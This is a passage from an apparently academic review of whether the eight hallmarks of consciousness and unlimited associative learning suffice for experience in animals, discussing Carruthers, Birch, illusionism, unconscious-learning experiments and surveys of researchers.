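- Other animals have something like a workspace, but the systems that receive its broadcasts resemble ours in some respects and not in others. One species may plan well but have little ability to reflect on its own states, for instance.
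- Resemblance comes in degrees and experience does not, so a yes-or-no answer would require a cut-off point.
- Nothing in our concept of experience supplies one. People form the concept by attending to a state of their own and thinking of it as "this". In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, a blog post, Carruthers says that someone who uses such a concept makes no commitment about underlying structure or function.

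Carruthers concludes that there is no answer to whether a monkey has states like "this". One could stipulate how much resemblance is enough, but according to *The Negative Semantic Argument*, that would not be a discovery. It would be like deciding whether a hot dog is a sandwich, when someone who already knows all about the bread and the sausage can only decide how to use the word.

Carruthers sees no mystery in this, because he thinks that if we knew every functional, representational and neural fact about a salmon, we would know everything about its mind. In the comments under the same post, he extends the conclusion to young children and some adults with brain damage. Simon, reviewing Carruthers's 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, reports that for Carruthers this makes no moral difference, because consciousness isn't what matters morally.

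If Carruthers is right, the claim that any living organism with the hallmarks is conscious is neither true nor false of bees, at least until someone stipulates a cut-off. But the dilemma also loses much of its force, because there would be no further question that a study of what animals perceive, remember and do leaves out.

Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, makes two objections. One is that Carruthers applies a double standard to the ordinary concept of experience. People tend to assume that experience has no degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers treats the first assumption as something no scientific discovery could overturn, but expects people to abandon the second. It would be just as reasonable to keep the second, abandon the first, and say that a bee is conscious to a lesser degree than a person. Carruthers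 needs a reason for treating the two assumptions so differently. The difficulty of imagining partial experience is a weak reason, since it is also difficult to imagine there being no fact about whether a dog feels pain.

Birch's other objection is that there might be a core broadcast mechanism that many animals definitely share with us, and experience might be linked to that core. The systems that receive the broadcast could then vary without affecting whether the animal is conscious.

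Black (2020), in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, sets out and then criticises Carruthers's view that workspace theory explains experience only because it also explains why people find experience so puzzling. On Carruthers's view, explaining this puzzlement requires broadcasts to reach the systems for reflective thought, which few if any other animals have, so a core workspace without those systems would not explain experience. Black replies that scientists rarely try to explain the puzzlement and instead look for the physical or functional basis of experience. Black also argues that people can tell by introspection that experience is connected with certain functions, which scientists could use to identify a workspace that other animals also have.

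Black also argues that Carruthers's reasoning proves too much. People's minds differ, so if resemblance to a particular workspace is what counts, there may be no fact about whether your neighbour is conscious. This objection seems unconvincing for healthy adults, because Carruthers accepts that a mind could resemble the standard case closely enough to count as conscious on any reasonable way of weighing the differences. The objection is more troubling when applied to young children, such as two-year-olds. Carruthers accepts that there is no fact about whether they are conscious, but many people would sooner give up the theory.

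Birch's objections show that workspace theory doesn't force anyone to accept Carruthers's conclusion. They leave open the possibility that there is a fact about whether bees are conscious, but they don't show that the hallmarks are a guide to it.

### The narrow evidence base

If there is such a fact, researchers still have to infer it from a small and unusual group of creatures. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of the narrow evidence base and treats it as a form of sampling bias. Nearly all the crucial experiments on consciousness use people or other vertebrates such as monkeys, and a theory that fits those experiments perfectly may fail for other creatures.

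A list of capacities that is meant to be sufficient may depend on a background condition that nobody has noticed. Someone who had struck thousands of dry matches on Earth might conclude that striking a dry match is sufficient to light it. But a match struck on the Moon would not light, because there is no oxygen there. The matches struck on Earth could not have shown that oxygen was needed, since it was always present.

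Experiments that compare a person's conscious and unconscious perceptions have the same weakness, because the person's body chemistry and type of brain don't change. Schwitzgebel is mainly concerned with artificial systems, which might lack some biological condition that all humans meet. A bee has far more in common with us than a computer does, including living neurons, but it doesn't have a vertebrate brain.

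Schwitzgebel reports that Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that unlimited associative learning (UAL) in a robot might not be enough for consciousness if the robot lacked other essential biological features, though they don't say which. If a robot might lack such a feature, they need a reason to think that bees and octopuses don't lack one too.

Schwitzgebel also warns that other creatures might produce experience differently from us, without the features that accompany it in humans, but that is not an objection to a list meant only to be sufficient.

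All generalisations go beyond the cases people have examined, so that alone is not a reason to reject the list. Nobody needs to test a particular spoonful of salt to know that it will dissolve in water. But chemists know why salt dissolves, so they know that the temperature of the water matters and the colour of the spoon doesn't. Nobody can explain experience in this way, so any difference between a bee and a person could matter.

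Schwitzgebel offers a reason to discount some of these differences, since it would be odd if we were the only sophisticated beings in the universe with experiences. This makes it less likely that experience requires, say, a cortex with exactly our arrangement of cells. But his argument is about aliens that communicate, cooperate and plan as richly as we do, so it gives much less support to the idea that a bee's modest version of the hallmarks is enough for experience.

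### What illusionists and physicalists make of the claim

So far this report has asked whether the hallmarks guarantee experience, as if everyone agreed on what experience is. Philosophers disagree about that, and for some of them the question has to change.

Illusionists hold that phenomenal properties don't exist. As Barcellos explains, they think mechanisms such as introspection create the impression that experience has a special felt quality. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that the usual realist idea of phenomenal consciousness is incoherent. If illusionists are right, no list of human capacities can be sufficient for phenomenal consciousness, because people have all those capacities without being phenomenally conscious.

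An illusionist might still find the hallmarks useful, because they work well as a list of what it takes to perceive the world and respond to it flexibly, and on the illusionist's view such a list leaves out nothing real. They work less well as an account of what produces the illusion. A creature presumably has to represent its own states in some way before it can get the wrong impression of them, and none of the eight hallmarks clearly requires that. An illusionist who wanted to list the conditions for the illusion might therefore ask for much the same ninth item as a higher-order theorist.

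Carruthers's view is close to illusionism, but he rejects the label. According to Barcellos, this is because illusions arise spontaneously, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, whereas Carruthers thinks people come to believe in irreducible felt qualities through philosophical reasoning. Carruthers also accepts that experience exists, if "experience" means a kind of broadcast content.

Many physicalists instead think that experience is real and entirely physical, but accept an explanatory gap, meaning that nobody could work out from a physical description of a brain that it has experiences. They attribute this gap to the special way in which people think about their own experiences. On this view, experience is itself some physical or functional property, so no law has to connect the hallmarks with something separate. The list is sufficient if every living organism with the hallmarks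 has that property.

Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, doubts that the term picks out a single property. It could refer to either of two properties that occur together in fully conscious humans. One is a type of neural activity found only in mammals, perhaps involving particular cells in the neocortex. The other is a more general functional property that many other animals share.

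If a community has only ever seen red balls and calls them "zibs", its past use of the word doesn't settle whether a green ball is a zib, because "zib" could mean either "ball" or "red ball". Birch argues that if these physicalists are right, past use of "phenomenal consciousness" also fails to settle which of two meanings it has. The vagueness is much greater than in an ordinary borderline case, such as a man who is nearly bald, because whole groups of animals would count as conscious on one meaning but not on the other.

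Suppose an octopus has all eight hallmarks. If "phenomenal consciousness" refers to the functional property, the octopus may well be conscious and the list may be sufficient, but neither is true if the term refers to the neural property. If nothing settles which property it refers to, the question of whether the list is sufficient has no answer either, and further research on octopuses won't provide one.

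This conclusion is close to the one Birch resisted in 2020. But it depends on a particular kind of physicalism, and the uncertainty would begin outside the mammals, whereas for Carruthers it may begin outside our own species. Birch also finds the result much more disturbing than Carruthers does, because he thinks a conscious being's interests deserve priority over those of a similar being without consciousness. There would then be no fact about how much priority an octopus's interests deserve.

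### One kind of consciousness or two?

The dilemma assumes that experience can be separated from awareness that outsiders can describe. Block draws a similar distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, reject the idea that these are two types of consciousness and propose that they are two conditions, both of which a state must meet to be conscious at all.

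One condition is that the state has potentially phenomenal content, meaning that the brain has organised the information in a way that could give it a distinctive feel. The other is that the rest of the system has access to this content, so that it can affect thought or behaviour at least slightly. Someone who realises at noon that a drill has been hammering all morning was therefore not conscious of it earlier, even if their auditory system processed the noise well. Block's superblindsighter, who has access to visual information but no visual experience, isn't visually conscious either.

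On this proposal, Masciari and Carruthers's perceptual awareness is not a minimal form of consciousness. A bee that had access to information about a yellow disc but no phenomenal content would be processing the disc unconsciously. The list of hallmarks looks well suited to the proposal at first, because broadcast provides access, and binding and integration may help organise perceptual content in the right way.

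Mudrik and colleagues allow that the functions of consciousness might depend only on access, in which case a system could perform them all without feeling anything. Whether this is possible depends on whether functionalism is true, and they take no position on that. They also leave open what makes content potentially phenomenal, and until someone explains this, nobody can check whether the hallmarks guarantee that content has this property.

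Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, doubts that the proposal settles anything. Block's distinction is easy to rephrase as one between two conditions, that there is something it is like to be in a state and that the state is available for reasoning and action. Block claims that a state can meet either condition without the other. That claim may be false, but Phillips argues that researchers can't refute it by defining consciousness so that it requires access.

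Defining consciousness so that the hallmarks are enough for it also wouldn't show that bees have experiences. To their credit, Birch and colleagues instead use "phenomenal consciousness" in the ordinary sense and make a claim about it that could be false. They therefore need evidence from cases in which someone can tell whether experience is present, and for now those cases are human.

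## What experiments on unconscious learning and attention show

Experimenters can hide a picture from someone's awareness and then test what that person still learns from it. If people could show all eight hallmarks together in response to stimuli they never experienced, it would be much harder to believe that the hallmarks guarantee experience. Finding that people never can would give Birch and colleagues some of the independent evidence their claim needs.

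### The prediction

Birch and colleagues predict that the experience of a stimulus and the ability to use it in unlimited associative learning (UAL) will come and go together. An experimenter could hide a stimulus with a mask, keep people's attention on something else, or show it to blindsight patients in the area where they report seeing nothing. In each case, people should lose the demanding forms of learning about the stimulus but may keep simpler ones:

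| Should disappear | May survive |
|---|---|
| Trace conditioning, with a gap between the stimulus and what it predicts | Delay conditioning, in which the two overlap |
| Second-order conditioning with compound stimuli | First-order conditioning |
| Telling novel compound stimuli apart | Telling simple stimuli apart |
| Quickly changing the value of a stimulus or action | Learning a value in the first place |

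The right-hand column is important because a mask that stopped all learning might have destroyed the information. Losing only the demanding forms of learning would suggest that those forms need something extra.

The authors also expect any pattern of brain activity that marks conscious perception to appear whenever a stimulus is available for UAL. They don't say which pattern that is, since researchers still disagree about it.

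Blindsight may be a poor test. *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* (Phillips, 2018) reviews evidence that people with blindsight have lost more than awareness. One patient, DB, matched coloured stimuli by wavelength alone, without the usual correction for lighting. Another, GY, could detect motion from changes in brightness but not from changes in an object's position or shape. A patient like this might fail to learn about a new compound because the damaged brain no longer represents whole objects, even if such learning doesn't require experience.

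### Tones and puffs of air

The best-known evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning. In experiments that Robert Clark and Larry Squire published in 1998, people heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye. According to Gottlieb, when the tone stopped before the puff, only people who noticed that the puff followed the tone learned to blink in anticipation. People could learn without noticing this connection if the tone was still sounding when the puff arrived. In a later study, Clark, Squire and Joseph Manns asked some people to predict the puff and others to predict their own blinks. Only those predicting the puff learned to blink in anticipation when there was a gap between the tone and the puff.

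These results fit the top row of the table, but they don't test the prediction directly, because everyone could hear the tone. Some people just weren't aware that it predicted the puff. *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2017) distinguishes learning without knowing what one has learned from learning about a stimulus one never consciously perceived. The prediction is about the second kind. People may also have noticed the connection because they had learned it, rather than learned it because they noticed it.

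Gottlieb mentions a 2012 experiment by Anat Arzi and colleagues in which people acquired trace conditioning while asleep. This counts against the idea that trace conditioning requires awareness, though sleepers can have experiences they later forget.

Brown and colleagues, the higher-order theorists, cite a 2014 study by Nicholas Balderston and colleagues that reported rapid responses in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, during trace fear conditioning with stimuli hidden from awareness. If the result is right, one element of UAL can occur unconsciously. But an animal could react this way to a sign of danger without being able to learn about compound stimuli, build chains of associations or quickly revise a value.

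Even simple fear conditioning to hidden stimuli is disputed. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* reports that people's skin responses differed between masked danger signals and masked safe ones, although many of the people could not tell the two apart. But the masked trials always came after unmasked ones, so people already knew which kind of stimulus signalled danger. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) cites a 2020 review by Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard as evidence that fear conditioning fails without awareness.

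### Winning money from hidden symbols

Instrumental conditioning, in which people learn which action brings a reward, is a harder kind of learning. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people can do this with symbols they don't consciously see.

Twenty people lay in a brain scanner while unfamiliar symbols flashed between two masking images for 33 or 50 milliseconds. After each symbol, they chose between a safe response and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and did nothing after a third. Anyone who always made the same choice would have finished with nothing. On average, participants won £7.50, and by the end 63% of their responses were correct.

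In a test of awareness, people saw two masked symbols three seconds apart and said whether they were different. They were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, nobody recognised any of them, but people preferred the ones that had won them money.

Most later attempts to find this effect have failed. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, tested 29 people at four levels of visibility and found no evidence of learning once they excluded the contribution of conscious perception. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, made the original task more sensitive and found evidence that people did not learn. People also didn't learn in a delay conditioning version, where the hidden stimulus was still present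 when the outcome arrived. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* similarly reports that people failed to link hidden stimuli with actions.

*Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) then reported a registered replication, for which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the replication as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

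The 2024 experiment gives the clearest comparison, because it tested the same people with both visible and masked symbols. Skora and colleagues analysed data from 25 of the 38 participants. They excluded 12 who had seen too many of the masked symbols and one who had apparently not paid attention. They measured learning by d′, which is zero when people respond to winning and losing symbols alike. It averaged 2.90 for visible symbols and 0.03 for masked ones. The masked result was about 17 times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned on the scale expected from barely visible symbols.

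The researchers also masked symbols that people had already learned about in plain view. People could no longer respond correctly to them.

These results fit the claim that UAL requires awareness, but they don't show the selective loss that Birch and colleagues predict. People also failed at simple delay conditioning, and masked symbols didn't even trigger responses that people had already learned. Perhaps too little information got past the mask for any of these tasks. Evidence for the prediction would have to come from a case in which the hidden stimulus still has some effect but people can't learn from it in the more demanding ways.

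### Arrows and stripes

Travers and colleagues found a case like this. They asked people to respond quickly to a target on the left or right of a screen, just after an arrow had appeared. In one block of trials, the arrow pointed to the target's side 75% of the time. In another, it pointed to the opposite side 75% of the time, so people would do better to expect the target opposite the arrow's direction.

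Masked arrows affected how fast people responded, so people were processing some information from them. But people adjusted to the reversal only when they could see the arrows. In a second experiment, which measured eye movements, the arrows were correct on 50%, 69% or 88% of trials, and people adapted to changes in this rate only when the arrows were visible.

This is better evidence than a complete failure to learn would be, but weak signals could still explain it. People have followed arrows all their lives, and a faint signal might be enough to trigger an old habit but not to change it. The experiments also tested what an arrow predicts, whereas the corresponding feature of UAL concerns how good or bad something is.

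Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, tested memory across a short delay in 531 people at 19 laboratories. Each person briefly saw a striped pattern and had to report two seconds later which way it was tilted. On trials in which people said they had seen nothing, they were right 55% of the time. Someone who remembered the tilt on a tenth of the trials and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

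People who were better at detecting the pattern also tended to remember it better, so a few faint glimpses might explain the result. To check, the researchers plotted memory against detection and drew the best-fitting line. For people who could not detect the pattern at all, the line predicted a memory score of 52.1%, still slightly better than chance.

Errors in measuring detection can make this method show unconscious memory where there is none. Suppose memory depends entirely on conscious detection, and scores start at 50% and rise by 10 percentage points for each unit of d′. If the average d′ is 0.5, the average score will be 55%. Now suppose that half the variation in measured detection is random error. The line fitted to the data will be only half as steep but will still pass through the average, so it will predict a score of 52.5% at zero detection, even though nobody remembered anything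 unconsciously. Vadillo and colleagues report that their measures were very reliable, which makes measurement error a less likely explanation.

If these findings are right, people can carry a little information across a two-second gap without awareness. This weakens the argument that trace conditioning needs consciousness just because it involves a gap. But it doesn't show that people can learn what the remembered information predicts.

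These experiments also leave much of UAL untested:

| Feature of UAL | Did learning about the hidden stimulus require it? |
|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | Yes, in the experiments with symbols |
| A gap in time | Yes, in most of the experiments with symbols |
| Easily changed values | Not quite. The arrows changed what they predicted, not how good or bad they were |
| Compound stimuli | No. People could have told two symbols apart by a single line |
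| Second-order conditioning | No |

These results don't show whether the parts of UAL can all work together without awareness. Travers and colleagues mention the possibility that every process people can perform consciously also has some unconscious version, and that consciousness makes many of these processes work better. If so, the parts of UAL might each occur unconsciously but work together properly only when the person is conscious of the stimulus.

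### Could unconscious attention explain UAL?

In *Attention explains the transition to unlimited associative learning better than consciousness*, Montemayor (2021) argues that the abilities in UAL could work without experience, because they are best understood as uses of attention and every kind of attention they require can occur unconsciously. If so, UAL might be necessary for consciousness, as attention may be, without being sufficient. Montemayor thinks the attention animals needed to find their way and catch prey explains the evolution of UAL better than consciousness does.

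There is good evidence that some kinds of attention don't need awareness. Gottlieb cites work by Robert Kentridge and colleagues in which blindsight patients could direct attention to part of their blind area and then did better on tasks there. In object-based attention, people who attend to one end of an object usually respond faster to something at its other end than to something equally far away on a different object. In 2013, Liam Norman, Charles Heywood and Kentridge reported this effect in healthy people who were not aware of the objects.

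Birch and colleagues reply that attention alone doesn't explain UAL. To learn about a new compound, an animal has to perceive its features as a pattern and distinguish that pattern from others, which they regard as a perceptual ability. This seems right. Attention also doesn't explain how an animal remembers that a certain flower contained nectar, or how it later revises the value it gives that flower.

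Montemayor's other premise has the same gap as the higher-order theorists' argument about the eight hallmarks. Experiments that each show one kind of attention operating unconsciously don't show that all the kinds can operate together unconsciously when learning a chain of new associations. Birch and colleagues admit that the evidence for their own view is also inconclusive.

But Montemayor is right that researchers can easily mistake an effect of attention for an effect of awareness. In Clark and Squire's experiments, a film that distracted people from the tone also disrupted trace conditioning. People may have failed to learn because they weren't attending, and the distraction may also have caused their lack of awareness.

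*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reports two experiments in which people learned from hidden cues when their attention was on the cue's location, but not when something briefly drew it away. The paper concludes that this learning needs attention but not awareness. Montemayor needs this kind of result, but it conflicts with the later failures to find any learning from hidden symbols. Inattention doesn't seem a likely explanation for the failure in Skora and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Each trial began with a cross for people to look at, and nothing in the task was meant to draw their attention away before the masked symbol appeared.

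### How to tell that a stimulus was unconscious

All these experiments need a way to establish that people were unaware of a stimulus. Phillips argues that every available way faces a dilemma.

Researchers who rely on what people say face the problem of the criterion. People differ in how sure they need to be before they say they saw something, and they tend to be cautious about faint stimuli. Someone may therefore have a dim experience and report seeing nothing. Phillips thinks this may be true even of blindsight. Doctors usually map a patient's blind area by asking whether the patient can see a light there. They then test for remaining vision by asking which of two intervals contained a stimulus. Caution lowers the number of "yes" answers to the first question but has little effect on the choice between intervals. The apparent gap between seeing and guessing could therefore come from the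 difference between the two questions. Results from GY, a patient with blindsight, are consistent with this explanation.

Researchers can instead require that people do no better than chance at detecting or identifying the stimulus. This raises what Phillips (2020) calls the problem of attribution. If a person can't use the information when asked, any remaining effect may come from a process inside the person rather than from anything the person perceives. For example, a hidden arrow might prepare the muscles of one hand without the person perceiving the arrow, even unconsciously.

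The memory experiment faces the problem of the criterion, because its main result comes from trials that people described as unseen. The estimate at zero detection is meant to avoid this, but it leaves the result more open to the problem of attribution. Pessiglione's experiment used a chance-level test, and its hidden symbols still seemed to influence people's decisions and preferences. Deciding and preferring look more like things a person does than a twitch of the hand does, so the result would have been a hard case for Phillips if other researchers had been able to repeat it.

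In 2024, Skora and colleagues used a very strict test of awareness. They asked whether each masked symbol was symmetrical and counted a correct answer as conscious if the person had even a hunch about it. Excluding those trials helps protect against false evidence of unconscious learning, but they probably had the strongest signal, so removing them makes a failure to learn less surprising.

Phillips suggests that whatever is enough for a person to perceive something may also be enough for them to perceive it consciously. If so, nobody ever perceives a stimulus unconsciously, and Birch and colleagues' prediction can't fail. But UAL would then have no special status as a sign of experience, because any learning about something an animal itself perceives would be just as good a sign, however simple the learning was.

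### Which theories make trace conditioning evidence?

Trace conditioning might not be good evidence of consciousness in a fly, even if people never acquired it unconsciously. Gottlieb reports that fruit flies can learn about a visual stimulus that disappeared up to 20 seconds before the event it predicts, but argues that only a few theories give us reason to think such flies are conscious.

Gottlieb holds that a fact is not evidence for a claim just because the claim is highly probable given that fact. A man who takes birth control pills is extremely unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills are not evidence that he won't, because they have nothing to do with it. Similarly, trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness only if the two probably have an explanatory connection.

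Global access is the best candidate for the connection. To learn across a gap, an animal must keep the stimulus in working memory, which Gottlieb equates with having it in the global workspace. According to workspace theory, this access makes the perception conscious, so for a workspace theorist the fly's learning is evidence of consciousness. There is also a connection on a closely related theory, in which attention makes perceptions available to working memory, and probably on perceptual reality monitoring.

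Other theories don't connect trace conditioning to consciousness in this way. Recurrent processing theory explains experience by loops within the visual system, whether or not the information reaches working memory. Most higher-order theories require a conscious fly to represent itself as being in a mental state, and Gottlieb sees no evidence that flies can do this. He concludes that trace conditioning and unlimited associative learning (UAL) are evidence of consciousness mainly for people who already accept something like workspace theory.

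This is a fair objection to calling UAL a theory-neutral sign of consciousness, but Gottlieb's standard may be too strict. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm even though neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, the brain processes that produce experience might also make trace conditioning possible. Gottlieb considers a similar reply and doubts that it works, partly because different neural processes might produce experience in different animals. Human experiments could show that learning and experience go together in people, but not that they share a cause in flies.

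### What result would count against the list?

We can imagine an experiment that tests all the capacities on the list together. The experimenter would show people masked coloured shapes, one at a time. Red squares and blue circles would be followed a second later by a reward, and red circles and blue squares by a loss. Neither colour nor shape alone would predict the outcome, so people would have to learn the combinations. The experimenter would then show another masked combination before the red square, so that it predicted the red square, and later swap the rewards and losses.

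If people learned all this and quickly adapted to the swap, but consistently said they had seen nothing, the result would refute the prediction that UAL and experience of a stimulus always occur together. It would count against the hallmarks only if they had also operated on the hidden shapes. If they had not, the claim that UAL requires all eight hallmarks might be wrong instead. Researchers would therefore also want evidence from the brain, for example that information about the shapes had reached many different systems.

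The more of UAL people could do with a hidden stimulus, the harder it would be to show that they had perceived it unconsciously. People who could learn so much about a red square could probably also guess its colour and shape when asked, so they would fail the strictest test of unawareness. The only evidence left would be their word that they had experienced nothing, which would make the problem of the criterion especially severe.

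The opposite result would be easier to obtain but also hard to interpret. If people failed the task with masked shapes, they might have failed because the signal was too weak. A better test would use shapes that people see on some trials and miss on others, and compare seen and missed trials on which they told the shapes apart equally well. If people showed the full set of capacities only when they saw the shapes, a weak signal would be a much less plausible explanation for the failures.

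Browning and Veit point out that unconscious UAL in people might not refute Ginsburg and Jablonka's claim that UAL is a sign that an animal has the machinery for consciousness. A human volunteer has that machinery even when it doesn't make a particular stimulus conscious, so the result wouldn't show that an animal without the machinery could do UAL.

The defence works for the claim that any organism with UAL is sometimes conscious. Browning and Veit also find a stronger claim in the 2019 book, that the processes behind UAL are minimal consciousness. The defence doesn't work for that claim, because if it were true, nobody could carry out UAL on a stimulus without experiencing it.

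To refute the weaker claim about organisms, researchers would need to find a living organism that has all eight hallmarks but never has any experiences. No experiment on healthy people could produce one. Someone who learned under a general anaesthetic would still have the brain of a conscious being, and researchers could not rely on a person who had permanently lost all experience to report the loss. Birch and colleagues can therefore keep the claim even if a prediction fails, but for the same reason a successful prediction would give it only limited support. It would show that people need experience to use these capacities on a stimulus, but an octopus or a bee might still use them without it.

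## How much agreement there is that the list suffices

No experiment on people can show directly that every organism with the eight hallmarks has experiences. Much of the case for the list therefore depends on whether researchers who hold different theories can accept it. In 2020 Birch and colleagues hoped to find a "hidden consensus" behind researchers' disputes over theories. A year later, after reading nine commentaries, they titled part of their reply "Less consensus than we thought?"

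### Why they expected agreement

Birch and colleagues were optimistic for two reasons. First, global workspace theory is popular, and the list includes a workspace. Second, some rival theories require less. Lamme's recurrent processing theory and Block's theory of fragile short-term memory both treat the integration of perceptual information as enough for experience, so their supporters should find the list more than sufficient. Birch and colleagues knew that higher-order theorists would disagree.

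The second reason works only if the list guarantees what each rival theory requires. A list can be longer or more demanding than a theory's own requirements and still leave out something the theory considers necessary.

### What the nine commentaries accepted

Four of the nine commentaries disputed sufficiency or implied that the list was incomplete. Brown and colleagues thought it lacked awareness of one's own states, and Rudrauf and Williford thought it lacked a geometrical point of view. Montemayor argued that the kinds of attention behind unlimited associative learning (UAL) can all operate without experience. Masciari and Carruthers denied that theorists agree even about the full human capacities. Adding awareness of one's own states and a geometrical point of view might satisfy the critics who wanted them, but it would not satisfy Montemayor, Masciari or Carruthers, who question the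 inference from such capacities to experience.

The other five mainly raised different issues. Irvine and Godfrey-Smith thought the framework gave learning too much weight, and Mallatt wanted it to identify which animals are not conscious. Levin asked when the UAL architecture appears in a developing animal, and what survives when a caterpillar with memories becomes a butterfly. Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo argued that the conditions were too centred on animals, because plants also adapt in remarkable ways. Birch and colleagues replied that there is no evidence of UAL in plants. Even if plants are conscious, that is no objection to a list meant only to be sufficient.

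The count of four against five doesn't reliably measure how common doubt about sufficiency is, because people tend to write commentaries when they have something to object to, and someone who says nothing against sufficiency may still doubt it. But the commentaries show that the doubts extend well beyond higher-order theorists.

### What each theory needs from the list

We can check whether the expected agreement was realistic by asking, for each theory, which hallmark would meet its requirements and whether the simplest form of that hallmark would be enough.

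| Theory | What it requires for experience | Hallmark meant to supply it | Does a minimal reading supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A network that amplifies information and broadcasts it to many systems | Global accessibility and broadcast | Only if a small, weak broadcast counts |
| Recurrent processing | Signals that return from higher sensory areas to lower ones | Binding and differentiation | Probably in evolved brains, though simple binding needs no loops |
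| Fragile short-term memory (Block) | A brief store that holds more of a scene than a person can report | Integration over time | Not clearly, since a record of one stimulus can bridge a gap |
| Midbrain theory (Merker) | A model of the body acting in the space around it | Agency and embodiment, with the self/other distinction | Doubtful |
| Higher-order | Suitable awareness of one's own states | None | No, unless marking signals as reliable is enough |
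| Integrated information | A set of parts with more integrated information than any set that overlaps it | None | Some part of the organism probably qualifies |
| Panpsychism | Only matter, for the simplest experiences | None | Yes, if the organism as a whole is a subject |

Workspace theory has the most obvious place on the list, but Dehaene's version requires more than sharing information. In the comparison of theories by Mudrik and colleagues, he describes a sudden "ignition", in which activity jumps and then stays fairly stable for about 100 to 200 milliseconds. While one content occupies the workspace, others have to wait. A brain that shared information gradually, without making other contents wait, could have the hallmark on a minimal reading and still lack what Dehaene considers essential. Birch and colleagues quote him as saying that he would not be surprised to find this sort of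 workspace in all mammals and probably many birds and fish, though he doesn't mention insects in that remark.

Recurrent processing theorists may be easier to persuade. According to Lamme, the first sweep of signals through the brain can detect faces and objects without any experience, so a minimal form of binding might belong to this unconscious stage. A brain could bind features this way by having a separate detector for every combination, but ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten positions would require 10,000 detectors, compared with 40 for the features alone. An animal that can learn about almost any new compound therefore probably combines features in another way, likely through loops. Lamme also calls the theory functionalist and says that loops happen to carry out the relevant functions in most brains, so a list of capacities is a reasonable way to state what the theory requires.

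A supporter of Merker's theory could accept the list with the self/other hallmark as first described, but reject it with the later, minimal description. In 2020 Birch and colleagues, citing Merker, described the hallmark in terms of interacting models of self, body and action that represent the moving animal in space. Their later reply describes only a capacity to register the difference between self-caused and other-caused stimuli and to process them differently. The robot that looks for chargers can do this by correcting its camera image for its own turns, without anything like the model Merker has in mind.

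Panpsychists don't have to accept that the list is sufficient either. Someone who thinks that electrons have experiences may still deny that a table does, so they need a rule for when many small subjects make up a larger one. "Biopsychists", who think that all living things are conscious, can accept that the list is sufficient because it applies only to living organisms, but they would accept this even if it contained no hallmarks.

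### Does phi above zero settle the matter?

Birch and colleagues think that integrated information theorists should accept the list if they agree that an evolved organism with all eight hallmarks would have some phi, the theory's measure of integration. This is easy to accept, since every animal with the hallmarks almost certainly has loops in its brain.

Integrated information theory assigns experience only to a "complex", a set of parts whose phi is higher than that of any other set that overlaps it, so having some phi isn't enough to be conscious. According to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), the theory suggests that the main complex in people is probably mostly in the back of the cortex.

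Suppose that a bee's whole brain had a phi of 2, one region had 5, and a separate region had 3. These numbers are invented, since nobody can calculate phi for a real brain. If no other set had a higher phi, the first region would be a complex. The second region would be one too, because it doesn't overlap the first. The whole brain would not be a complex, even though its phi was above zero, because it overlaps a region with a higher phi. The bee would therefore contain two separate subjects, and its whole brain would not be a subject.

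The bee's capacities might also depend on parts of the brain outside either complex. Integrated information theorists hold that systems outside the main complex often carry out cognition unconsciously. If so, a bee could learn about flowers mostly through circuits that contribute nothing to its experience.

Birch and colleagues could reply that the theory also locates a person's experience in only part of the brain, and we still call the person conscious. On this view, an organism with the hallmarks is conscious as long as some suitable part of it is. This reply is reasonable, but the same reasoning would apply to any animal with a few neurons connected in a loop, even one with none of the hallmarks. Integrated information theorists could therefore accept that the list is sufficient while thinking that the hallmarks have nothing to do with why.

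### What researchers say they believe

Surveys cover more researchers than the commentaries do, but neither of the two most useful surveys asked about the hallmarks. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the 2018 or 2019 annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. They rated ten theories, and most found at least three promising.

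| Theory | Share who found it promising |
|---|---|
| Predictive processing | 61% |
| Global workspace | 58% |
| Higher-order | 54% |
| Integrated information | 45% |
| Recurrent processing | 39% |

Workspace theory was popular, as Birch and colleagues assumed, but so were higher-order theories, whose supporters they had expected to reject the list. The shares who found each promising add up to 112%, so if everyone rated both, at least 12% found both promising, and at most 46% found workspace theory promising but not higher-order theories. The ratings of these two were also more strongly linked than those of any other pair.

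About 35% of the researchers said that consciousness requires higher-order states. Unless they think that anything with the hallmarks also has such states, they should reject the list as sufficient. That would leave at most about 65% who could accept it, below the 75% that Francken and colleagues required for a consensus.

In addition, 34%, possibly including many of the same people, thought that philosophical zombies are possible under the actual laws of physics. Birch and colleagues can ignore zombies that would need different laws, but someone who thinks a zombie could exist in this world can't accept any list of capacities as sufficient. However, some of the 34% may believe that further laws, outside physics, connect brains with experience and rule zombies out.

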